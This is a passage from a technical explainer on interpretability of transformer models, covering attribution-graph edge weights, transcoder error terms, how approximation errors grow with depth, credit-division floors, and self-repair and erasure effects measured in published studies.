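Suppose a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and a target feature $t$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_t$. The source adds $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream. With attention and normalisation frozen, a matrix $J$ carries this vector to the target's layer and position. It sums over every route through attention heads and skip connections but leaves out the MLPs, whose features and errors are nodes of their own. The target's input is the dot product of what arrives with $e_t$, so the edge weight is

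$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} J\, d_s$$

For a cross-layer feature, we add up one such term for each layer it writes to before the target:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target, and $d_s^{\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. For an embedding or an error term, the vector itself takes the place of $a_s d_s$.

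To continue the example, suppose the token's embedding is $(-1,-1)$. A head in the next layer gives the token's position a weight of 0.5, and the value and output matrices together multiply a vector by 4, so $J$ doubles every vector. The target feature is at a later position and has the encoder vector $(1,2)$. For simplicity, nothing else contributes to the target feature, and the normalisation divisors are 1.

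| Source | Vector written | After $J$ | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Second feature | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 3) | 7 |
| Error term | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Embedding | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) | −6 |
| Sum | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 |

The edges add up to the target's input before the threshold is applied, apart from any bias. Without the error term, the input would be 5, so a feature with a threshold of 6 would wrongly be off.

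One backward pass per target gives all of its incoming edges, as with a readout vector. Hanna and Ameisen limited their graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, and computing each one took from a few seconds for Qwen-3 0.6B to a minute or two for Qwen-3 14B. Qwen-3 14B completed "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". In the graph for this prompt, features for "accountant" fed into features that promote "an", so the model seemed to have selected the noun before the article.

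The final target doesn't have to be a logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced features to the score of a linear classifier for concepts such as toxicity, which a model may represent without expressing them in the next word.

### How much influence comes from errors

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a contribution back to one has to stop there. Each MLP layer has one error term per token. A 100-token prompt in the 18-layer model, which has 17 MLPs, therefore produces 1,700 error terms, alongside about 8,800 active features.

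To measure their importance over many steps, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide them by their total. They call the resulting table $A$ and calculate

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of $B$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths between two nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. Influence therefore differs from contribution. In the example, the error term supplies 3/20, or 15%, of the target's normalised input, but 3 of the 8 units in the signed sum. Influence also shares a weakness with attention rollout, because it counts two paths in full even when they cancel each other.

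Two scores summarise a graph. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error terms. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from sources other than error terms, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines similar scores for Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, in which only features that a user has grouped count as explained.

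Suppose the target in the example supplies 85% of a logit's normalised input, another error term supplies the remaining 15%, and the two earlier features get all their input from the embedding. The replacement score is then $0.85 \times 0.85$, or about 0.72, because an error enters at both steps. The completeness score is 0.88.

Ameisen and colleagues publish these scores for one prompt whose completion is "telephone":

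| Transcoders for the 18-layer model | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting at errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The last column is one minus the replacement score. The two types have nearly equal completeness, so the difference in replacement probably comes from path length. If 80% of the input is explained at each step and the average path has 2.3 steps, about 60% is explained over the whole path. With 78% and 3.7 steps, about 40% is. These figures are close to the published scores, even though the path lengths come from the Copenhagen prompt.

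The graphs that people read are pruned, so they leave out more. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default pruning keeps 55 nodes and gives a completeness of 0.70, counting pruned nodes as errors. A graph of 236 nodes reaches 0.87.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) includes the total and mean influence of error terms among the inputs to a classifier that detects faulty reasoning. In a local replacement model, an error term is the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The paper instead describes these terms as the model's "direct pass-through states", but information that passes through unchanged travels along the skip connections.

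### Omissions that leave no error

A small error term doesn't guarantee a good explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the attribution graph mostly shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It doesn't show that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. Freezing the attention weights removes this step from the graph without increasing the error terms.

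The standard graph includes only active features, so it also omits inactive ones that help explain the output. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question concerns a well-known person. Their inactivity helps explain why the model answers.

The labels can be inaccurate too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so features labelled "say 'during'" must each represent something narrower. The researchers often group related features by hand into a "supernode". In their study of addition, they at first mistook a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5. Such a mistake affects the explanation without changing the vectors, so the sum stays exact and the error term stays the same.

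### What the remainder contains

We can measure an error term's length and edges, but unlike a feature, it has no list of inputs on which it is active. It is a different vector for every token and prompt, and it may combine several things the dictionary missed.

Early evidence about what the remainder contains came from sparse autoencoders. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split their reconstruction error into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activation and a part that it cannot. New autoencoders trained on each part, for a Gemma model, reconstructed the nonlinear part less accurately and learned less interpretable features from it. The length of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation. The paper suggests that this part may contain fewer features that a dictionary has yet to learn. If so, a larger dictionary would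 help more with the linear part.

These results may not fully apply to transcoders. An autoencoder's error is a failure to represent an activation, but a transcoder's error can also be a failure to approximate the MLP's computation.

The remainder affects the model's behavior. Shi and colleagues report that removing the residual-stream error terms from the circuits of Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model. Error terms can also make a model's computation hard to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because such text is unlike most of its training data.

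Features that the learned components miss can also be hard to distinguish from features that the model never had. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences about how many animals remain after some leave. They found features for the answer more often when it was 1, 2 or 3 than when it was larger. The models may represent small numbers in a special way, or the transcoders may have missed the features for larger numbers, in which case those features would be in the error terms.

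*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested what happens to the remainder when researchers change a feature. Predictions that used the exact new values of all the later features but kept the remainder from before the intervention had a mean error of 0.269. Replacing that remainder with the one from the changed run reproduced the change up to rounding. The remainder had therefore changed with the intervention, although the graph treats it as fixed.

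## How error grows with depth

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so an error made at one layer affects all the layers after it. Those layers can shrink the error, pass it along unchanged or enlarge it. To predict the error at the output, we need to know how large an error each layer introduces and how the later layers change it.

### The error recursion

Let $F_\ell$ be the true computation of layer $\ell$ and $\hat F_\ell$ an approximation of it, such as a layer with its MLP replaced by a transcoder. The original model computes $h^\ell = F_\ell(h^{\ell-1})$, and the approximate model computes $\hat h^\ell = \hat F_\ell(\hat h^{\ell-1})$. The error after layer $\ell$ is $e_\ell = \hat h^\ell - h^\ell$. If we add and subtract $\hat F_\ell(h^{\ell-1})$, it splits into two parts:

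$$e_\ell = \underbrace{\hat F_\ell(\hat h^{\ell-1}) - \hat F_\ell(h^{\ell-1})}_{\text{old error, passed through the layer}} + \underbrace{\hat F_\ell(h^{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h^{\ell-1})}_{\text{new error}}$$

The new error is what the approximation gets wrong when its input is correct. Published reconstruction errors usually measure this part alone.

The gain of a layer is the factor by which it changes the length of the old error. Suppose every layer has the same gain $g$ and adds a new error of length 0.05, and all the errors point in the same direction. After 24 layers, the length of the total error is

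$$0.05\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{23})$$

If the errors are instead perpendicular to one another, as random directions in a high-dimensional space nearly are, their squared lengths add. With a gain of 1, the total error has length $0.05\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.24.

| Gain per layer | Errors in the same direction | Perpendicular errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| 1.1 | 4.42 | 1.07 |

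The totals differ by a factor of about 40, although each layer adds the same amount of new error in every case. The differences widen in deeper models. With a gain of 0.9, the total cannot exceed 0.5 at any depth, but with a gain of 1.1, it reaches almost 6,900 after 100 layers if the errors are aligned.

The gain also determines which layers' errors matter most. At a gain of 1.1, an error of 0.05 made in the first of 24 layers grows to 0.45 by the end, while the last layer's error is still 0.05. At a gain of 0.9, the first layer's error has almost disappeared by the end.

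An average over layers can therefore be misleading. If each of 24 layers makes an error of 0.05 and the gain is 1.1, the total error is 4.4. If the third layer's error is 0.5 instead, the total rises to about 7.8. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. According to its text, the normalised squared error is below 0.02 for all 32 layers, but according to a note to its results table, the fit is worse in layers 3 to 10 and partially collapses in layer 3. Even a normalised squared error of 0.02 means the error vector is about 14% as long as the typical variation in the MLP's output, because the measure is a ratio of squared lengths.

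### Worst-case theorems

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the approximate layers have constants $L_1, \dots, L_n$ and the new error at layer $\ell$ is at most $\varepsilon_\ell$, the recursion gives a bound on the final error:

$$\lVert e_n \rVert \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \varepsilon_\ell \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{n} L_k$$

This holds for any network whose layers have finite constants. When the constants exceed 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth.

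Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a related theorem about changes to a network's weights. It covers fully connected ReLU networks with $d$ layers, no biases and inputs of length at most $B$. If each weight matrix $W_i$ changes by a matrix $U_i$, the output changes by at most

$$e\,B \left(\prod_{i=1}^{d} \lVert W_i\rVert\right) \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\lVert U_i\rVert}{\lVert W_i\rVert}$$

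Here $e \approx 2.718$, and $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The theorem also requires the size of each change, $\lVert U_i\rVert$, to be at most $\lVert W_i\rVert/d$. With 24 layers, matrices that stretch by up to 2 and a change of 1% in each, the bound is about 11 million times $B$. The output could be as long as 17 million times $B$, so the bound is about 65% of the largest possible output.

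Transformers don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions because they have attention, normalisation and skip connections. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Normalisation bounds the inputs in practice, so a finite constant may exist, but it can be very large.

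A bound that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far above the actual error. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound allows a gain of 4, but together the two layers leave every vector unchanged. An error reaches the bound only if it leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

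Skip connections make the bound even looser. If each block on its own can stretch a difference by a factor of 0.5, a layer that adds the block's output to its input has a constant of up to 1.5. Over 48 blocks, this allows a gain of 280 million. But a block's response to an error may be perpendicular or opposed to it, and then the gain is close to 1 or below. Veit and colleagues deleted whole blocks from a 54-block image network, and in most cases its accuracy hardly changed. If errors normally grew at anything like the worst-case rate, these deletions would have severely reduced accuracy.

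The norm of the residual stream also grows with depth in many models. An early error whose norm stays the same then makes up a smaller fraction of the stream, and normalisation scales it down with everything else before the next block. None of this guarantees a gain below 1. The theorems only bound the growth of errors, so researchers have to measure it in trained models.

### Exact sums with frozen gates

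DecompX and DePass have no reconstruction error, since their streams add up to the original activation at every layer. An error appears only when someone uses the streams to predict the effect of removing one.

Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2) = 1$, where stream $a$ supplies the 3 and stream $b$ the −2. A neuron in the next layer takes this output $h$ and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h+1) = 3$. Both neurons are on, so freezing their gates replaces each ReLU with multiplication by 1. If we remove $a$, the first neuron outputs 0 in the actual network but −2 in the frozen one.

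| | Original run | Actual network without $a$ | Frozen prediction without $a$ | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| After the second layer | 3 | 1 | −3 | 4 |

The second neuron stays on in the actual network, so its frozen gate is correct and adds no new error. But the neuron doubles the existing error because its weight is 2.

If the second neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h-1)$ instead, both parts of the recursion appear. Without $a$, the actual network gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, while the frozen prediction is $2\times(-2)-1 = -5$. The error of 5 consists of the old error doubled, which is 4, and a new error of 1, which arises because the frozen prediction keeps the second neuron on when it should now be off too.

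Frozen normalisation has a similar effect. If removing a large stream halves the root mean square of an activation, the network divides the remaining streams by half as much, so they reach the next block at twice their former size. A prediction that keeps the old divisor misses this doubling. When a stream is added or enlarged, the prediction overstates the change, because the network would raise the divisor and reduce it.

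Ameisen and colleagues measured how errors of this kind grow in a language model. In their local replacement model, transcoder features can switch on or off in response to a change, but the attention weights, normalisation divisors and error terms stay fixed. They made the same change to an activation in this model and in the original, then compared the effects at later layers.

One layer after the change, the predicted and true effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If that error is relative to the squared length of the true effect, the difference between them was about 63% as long as the true effect. The mismatch then grew substantially from layer to layer. The predicted effect's direction became gradually less accurate, but its size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors are the cause, which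 is plausible because a frozen divisor cannot rise to limit a growing change.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but their predictions were slightly less accurate in direction and had worse errors in magnitude. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about effects one or two layers away than about effects across the whole model.

### Rounding errors

Even a prediction for the recorded input is exact only up to rounding. *DifFRACT* measured the effects of this rounding error in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that runs the same network four times, removing noise from the image at each step. At only one of the four steps, the researchers replaced 16 of the network's blocks with an error-corrected local replacement model. They then compared the final image with the original, in the compressed form the model generates.

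| Step with the replacement | Ordinary steps afterwards | Mean squared error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.025 | 0.158 |
| Second | 2 | 0.0031 | 0.056 |
| Third | 1 | 0.00054 | 0.023 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.000079 | 0.009 |

With each additional ordinary step, the error is 2.4 to 2.8 times as large. If the replacement makes a similar rounding error at every step, this is the factor by which one full run of the network, through 57 blocks, multiplies an error. The errors therefore grow, but far less than a worst-case bound would allow. The images still looked practically the same as the originals because the errors started out tiny.

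Within a single run, the error also rose steadily over the 16 blocks. For one representative prompt, the average difference from the original reached 0.006 in the part of the network that processes the image and 0.018 in the part that processes the text.

### Large shares that cancel

Component streams can grow even when their sum does not. Suppose one stream is $(5,0)$ and another is $(-5,1)$, and each of 24 layers multiplies the first coordinate by 1.1. After the last layer, the streams' first coordinates are 49.2 and −49.2. These still sum to 0, the activation's first coordinate, so the recomposition is exact.

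When two streams' shares are each about 50 in size and nearly cancel, a 1% error in either shifts their total by about 0.5. The error could come from a slightly wrong gate, a different way of dividing a bias, or low numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so two shares of this size can't represent a small difference accurately. Adding up the sizes of the shares, ignoring sign, and dividing by the size of their actual sum indicates how sensitive a decomposition is to such errors.

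The ratio rule for ReLU, GELU and SiLU never enlarges a stream at the neuron, so in a forward pass this growth comes from the weight matrices. In backward methods that divide credit in proportion to signed contributions, the division can also cause growth. If a component's input is the sum of 3 and −2, one unit of credit is divided into shares of 3 and −2. The shares add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 5. After three such divisions, the absolute values can add up to 125.

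Chen and colleagues deal with this in UNPACK by setting a floor on the denominator. For contributions $r_1, r_2, \dots$, they divide by

$$D = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\cdot\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\; \beta\sum_i |r_i|\Big)$$

with $\beta = 0.8$. In the example, the plain sum is 1 and the floor is $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, so the shares become 0.75 and −0.5. The absolute values now add up to 1.25, which is the most that one division can ever produce, because $1/\beta = 1.25$. Three divisions give at most 1.95 instead of 125.

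In exchange, the shares no longer add up to the credit that came in. Here they sum to 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost. After three such divisions, less than 2% would be left. Credit is also lost when cancellation is far from complete, because with $\beta = 0.8$ the floor takes effect whenever contributions of the minority sign make up more than 10% of the absolute total. That is probably common when many components contribute in both directions.

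The floor also doesn't rule out exponential growth, since 24 divisions that each multiply the absolute credit by 1.25 could still increase it by a factor of about 210. Setting $\beta$ to 1 or more would rule it out, but then every division with mixed signs would lose credit.

Chen and colleagues tested different values of the floor parameter $\beta$ on 15 short prompts, using the deletion test described earlier. Without a floor, UNPACK did no better than chance, with a positive area between the two deletion curves on 53% of the prompts. For every tested value from 0.2 to 2, the area was positive on all the prompts, and its average ranged from 0.045 to 0.060 with no clear trend.

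At $\beta = 2$, every division at least halves the total credit, yet the result hardly changes. A test of token order can show that uncontrolled amplification ruins the ranking, but it barely detects leakage. To say that a token contributed 30% of a logit, one needs to know how much credit has leaked.

### Comparing stepwise and whole-layer attributions

If errors build up when we combine attributions step by step, the combined result should differ from an attribution computed in a single step. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) compares the two within single layers of BERT, using integrated gradients.

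For each attention head $h$, they calculate the share $a_{ij}^{h}$ of input token $i$ in the head's output at position $j$. They then calculate the share $m_j^{h}$ of that head in the layer's final output at $j$, after the MLP. Multiplying the shares and adding over heads gives the stepwise attribution

$$c_{ij} = \sum_h a_{ij}^{h}\, m_j^{h}$$

Suzuki and colleagues also apply integrated gradients to the whole layer at once, which gives a direct attribution $w_{ij}$. Both $c_{ij}$ and $w_{ij}$ sum to 1 over the input tokens by construction, so comparing their totals would not show how much they differ. Suzuki and colleagues instead measure the distance between the two sets of shares, $\sqrt{\sum_i (c_{ij}-w_{ij})^2}$, and average it over all layers and positions for 1,700 English sentences.

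Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, and the result depended heavily on which baseline was used. Across many combinations of baselines for the individual steps, the smallest distance was 0.214 when the whole-layer attribution started from a copy of token $j$ at every position, and 0.769 when it started from zeros. For scale, moving 15% of the total from one token to another produces a distance of 0.21, and moving 54% produces one of about 0.77.

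Suzuki and colleagues warn that the distances for different whole-layer baselines are not comparable. The skip connection may be much of the reason. Their stepwise calculation passes only through attention heads and holds the skip connection fixed. With a baseline of zeros, the whole-layer calculation also attributes to token $j$ what it sends through the skip connection, so the two calculations measure different things. With a baseline of copies of token $j$, the skip connection at position $j$ never changes, so it receives no attribution in either calculation.

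The remaining distance of 0.214 better indicates what stepwise composition loses. Part of it may come from multiplying single numbers, as attention rollout does, which discards the vectors' directions. This distance applies to two steps within one layer, and the experiment did not test how the mismatch grows over BERT's 12 layers.

### Learned components without error terms

A full replacement model has no error terms, so each transcoder receives an input that earlier transcoders have distorted. Because the attention layers run normally, errors can also change where the heads attend.

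Ameisen and colleagues measured about 50% agreement with the original model's top prediction, but only on prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues repeat the figure without mentioning this restriction. A somewhat distorted model would probably still match the original's very confident predictions, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. However, the figure also excludes prompts that the original got wrong, where agreement could be lower.

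This kind of agreement is a strict test, because a single bad reconstruction anywhere can change the answer. It is also coarse, because it doesn't measure the size of the error. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 41% and 40%, a tiny error can reverse their order, but if one word is far more likely than the rest, it may stay on top despite a large error.

*DifFRACT* replaced 32 MLPs in the diffusion model with transcoders, two in each of 16 blocks, at all four steps. By the end of training, the normalised squared errors of the individual transcoders ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 on the image side and from 0.001 to 0.011 on the text side. Over 512 prompts, the resulting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the originals. They kept the overall composition and the placement of objects, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The paper treats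 this as sufficient for circuit analysis, which seems reasonable for a circuit that determines which object appears, but less so for one that determines a fine detail.

The effect of an approximation error also depends on where it enters. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues (2025) saw severe disruption when they removed the error terms of autoencoders on the residual stream. Such an autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole stream, including everything that earlier blocks wrote, so whatever it misses is lost to every later layer. An MLP transcoder replaces only one block's output and leaves the rest of the stream intact, so the same percentage error is usually a smaller fraction of the stream.

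Error terms prevent errors from growing on the original prompt, but they can also keep the model working after its features are removed. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) looked in a Gemma model's transcoders for features that represent a language or a concept. On some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active features did not change the output. The researchers suggest that the error terms carried some of the relevant information.

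### Better reconstruction, worse replacement

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the components with the smallest reconstruction error did not make the best replacement model. The paper compared transcoders with a much simpler approximation, which keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP and sets the others to zero.

The fraction of variance unexplained compares each layer's approximate output with the true one. The KL divergence compares the replacement model's next-token probabilities with the original's and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first did badly on both measures. Their fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, so they were less accurate than a constant vector equal to the average output.

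Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix per layer to adjust the pruned output. This lowered the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although the unexplained variance was still much higher. Adding more terms, such as a learned skip connection from the layer's input, improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. They found the same pattern in other models and concluded that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

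A possible reason, given the recursion, is that reconstruction error weights every direction equally, while later layers amplify some directions and ignore others. An error of 0.5 in a direction that no later layer uses has no effect on the output, but an error of 0.1 in a direction with a gain of 10 becomes an error of 1.

However, some of the neurons' advantage in this comparison may come from the training objective. The correction matrices were trained partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct.

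A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee the right gain. Suppose a layer simply returns its input, and an approximation squares it. On an input of 1, both return 1, so the approximation adds no error. On an input of 1.01, five true layers in a row return 1.01, but five approximations in a row return about 1.37. The approximation has the correct value at 1 but twice the correct slope, so it roughly doubles any small error that reaches it.

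Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence of such a mismatch when they compared how transcoders and MLPs respond to small changes in their inputs. The responses agreed mainly for transcoder features that closely match a single neuron. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons' responses were at least as close to the MLP's as the full transcoder's were, even without the correction matrix. The other features helped to reproduce the output, but not how it changes with the input.

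### Reducing the growth

Transcoders normally train on activations from the original model, then receive distorted ones in a full replacement model. One remedy is to train them on the distorted inputs, so that each transcoder learns to work with the errors of the earlier ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways of training and testing that separate the parts of the recursion:

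- In the single-layer version, only one MLP is replaced at a time, which shows what one layer's new error does to the output.
- In the clean-input version, all MLPs are replaced, but each transcoder still receives the original model's activations. New errors accumulate without passing through later transcoders.
- In the error-propagating version, each transcoder receives the distorted activations, as it would in an actual replacement model.

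A transcoder that reproduced each MLP's computation exactly would do about equally well in all three. A large gap between the clean-input and error-propagating results suggests that the transcoders respond to errors differently from the MLPs they replace.

Training on distorted inputs can improve predictions but make the explanation less faithful to the original model. Suppose an early transcoder leaves one coordinate 0.2 too high, and a later MLP in the original model adds 1 to that coordinate. If training rewards only a correct final result, the later transcoder can learn to add 0.8 instead. The stream is then correct, but some of the later features represent a correction that the original model never makes.

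Another remedy is to train all the components end to end, by comparing the replacement model's next-token probabilities with the original's. Training then concentrates on errors that reach the output. In an earlier comparison, VPD, a method that decomposes a model's parameters, gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders trained on squared error. VPD trains end to end, so its advantage could have come from the training objective. To control for this, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trained both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders end to end as well.

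End-to-end training gives the components more freedom to differ internally from the original model. Two layers can both be wrong without penalty if their errors cancel and the final probabilities are right. Ameisen and colleagues instead require their transcoders to match every MLP's output, partly because they hope this keeps the mechanisms similar. Some objectives compromise by combining both requirements, like the one for Shabalin and Piotrowski's correction matrices.

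With cross-layer transcoders, errors can enter at fewer steps. If each of the seven "Copenhagen" features in the earlier example passed on 95% of the information, about 70% would remain after the seventh. The early feature that replaces them would lose 5% only once. It also takes its input from an early layer, where few errors have accumulated. This may be why, in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, full replacement models with cross-layer transcoders matched the original model's top prediction more often than those with one transcoder per layer.

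## Contribution and causal effect

People often use contribution scores to decide which parts of a model matter. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The shares add up to the output.
2. A component with a large share therefore did much to produce the output.
3. Removing that component would therefore change the output a great deal.

Suppose a logit of 10 splits into shares of 6, 3 and 1 for three heads. Checking that the shares sum to the logit takes only arithmetic. Calling the first head the main source of the output also requires a reasonable rule for allocating shares and, in a longer sum, that no other share cancels the 6. To predict that the logit would fall to 4 if we removed this head, we must assume that the rest of the network would still write exactly what it wrote before.

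### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two terms from causal inference for this distinction. The direct effect of a component is the change in the output when its vector changes and every other component keeps its original value. The total effect is the change in the output when later components also change in response.

They show that a block's share in direct logit attribution is, apart from its sign, the direct effect of setting that block to zero with the final normalisation divisor frozen. The share is therefore a causal effect, but in a network whose other parts cannot react. In the real network,

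$$\text{total effect} = -\,\text{share} + \text{response of the other parts}$$

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the share, because ablating a component also disrupts whatever later layers compute from its output. They measured both for every attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. The share was larger than the total effect for most layers and prompts.

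Early layers, by contrast, had almost no direct effect on the logits, but ablating them had large total effects. A ranking by direct shares would put them near the bottom.

### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for a removed one. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than in the original run. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less once an attention layer supporting that token was removed.

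At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a share of 1 would have a total effect of only about −0.3. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in single attention heads on ordinary training text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect. If the replacement lowers the direct effect by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

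Self-repair appeared in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, share and total effect had no clear relationship, so multiplying all the shares by a constant such as 0.3 would not correct them.

Part of the repair requires no backup component, because removing a head usually lowers the final normalisation divisor and so enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no other component responds, the change in the logit is

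$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15 and the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears. If $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's share. If $S/S' = 1.04$, the logit rises by 0.08. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

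### Signals that later components erase

A large share can also go with a small total effect because another component cancels it. McGrath and colleagues separate this case from self-repair with a toy model in which the output is $y = x + f$, and $x$ normally equals some input value $u$. With $u = 5$:

| | Share of $x$ | Share of $f$ | Output | Output with $x$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: $f = -x$ | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
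| Self-repair: $f = 0$ if $x = u$, otherwise $u$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Removing $x$ doesn't change the output in either case. Under self-repair, $x$ did supply the output of 5, but we can't detect the backup from the shares. Under erasure, nothing $x$ supplied survived, which we can see by looking at both shares.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found erasure in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. They took the output $b$ of one layer 0 head and measured how much of it was present in the residual stream $a$ at later points:

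$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The ratio stayed near 1 from when the layer 0 head wrote its output until the attention block of layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the signal. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted the layer 0 head's output from the values these heads take in, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to the signal itself.

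Direct logit attribution gives the writing head and the erasing heads separate shares. Across 30 text samples, these shares had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the writing head's apparent contribution.

In the sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the layer 0 head appeared to support "bottom" over "top". But its share stayed the same when it received unrelated text, whereas the shares of other high-scoring heads changed sharply. Its contribution therefore didn't depend on what the sentence said. A constant push towards "bottom" can still affect the logit, so this test alone doesn't prove that the head had no effect.

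Carrying the head's output forward as a component stream should remove much of this problem. The erasing heads copy the signal with its sign reversed, mainly through their values, and with attention frozen, that copy is still attributed to the original head. The stream would then shrink at layer 2, while the separate terms of the block sum would stay large.

The GELU-4L result concerns a single head in a small model, but newer evidence suggests that partial cancellation is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote.

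The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model and developed during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing vector. A layer can therefore cancel part of a signal in an ordinary run and replace part of it after an ablation.

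The cancellation is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer's response to small changes and examined the directions in which the earlier layer had written most. The next layer reversed the signal almost completely in many of these directions and strengthened it by about half in others. But the 50 directions they examined for each case covered just over 15% of the earlier layer's output, measured by squared length.

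GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Much of the evidence for circuit-finding methods comes from GPT-2 small, so a method that works well on that model may be applied to more cancellation in a Llama model.

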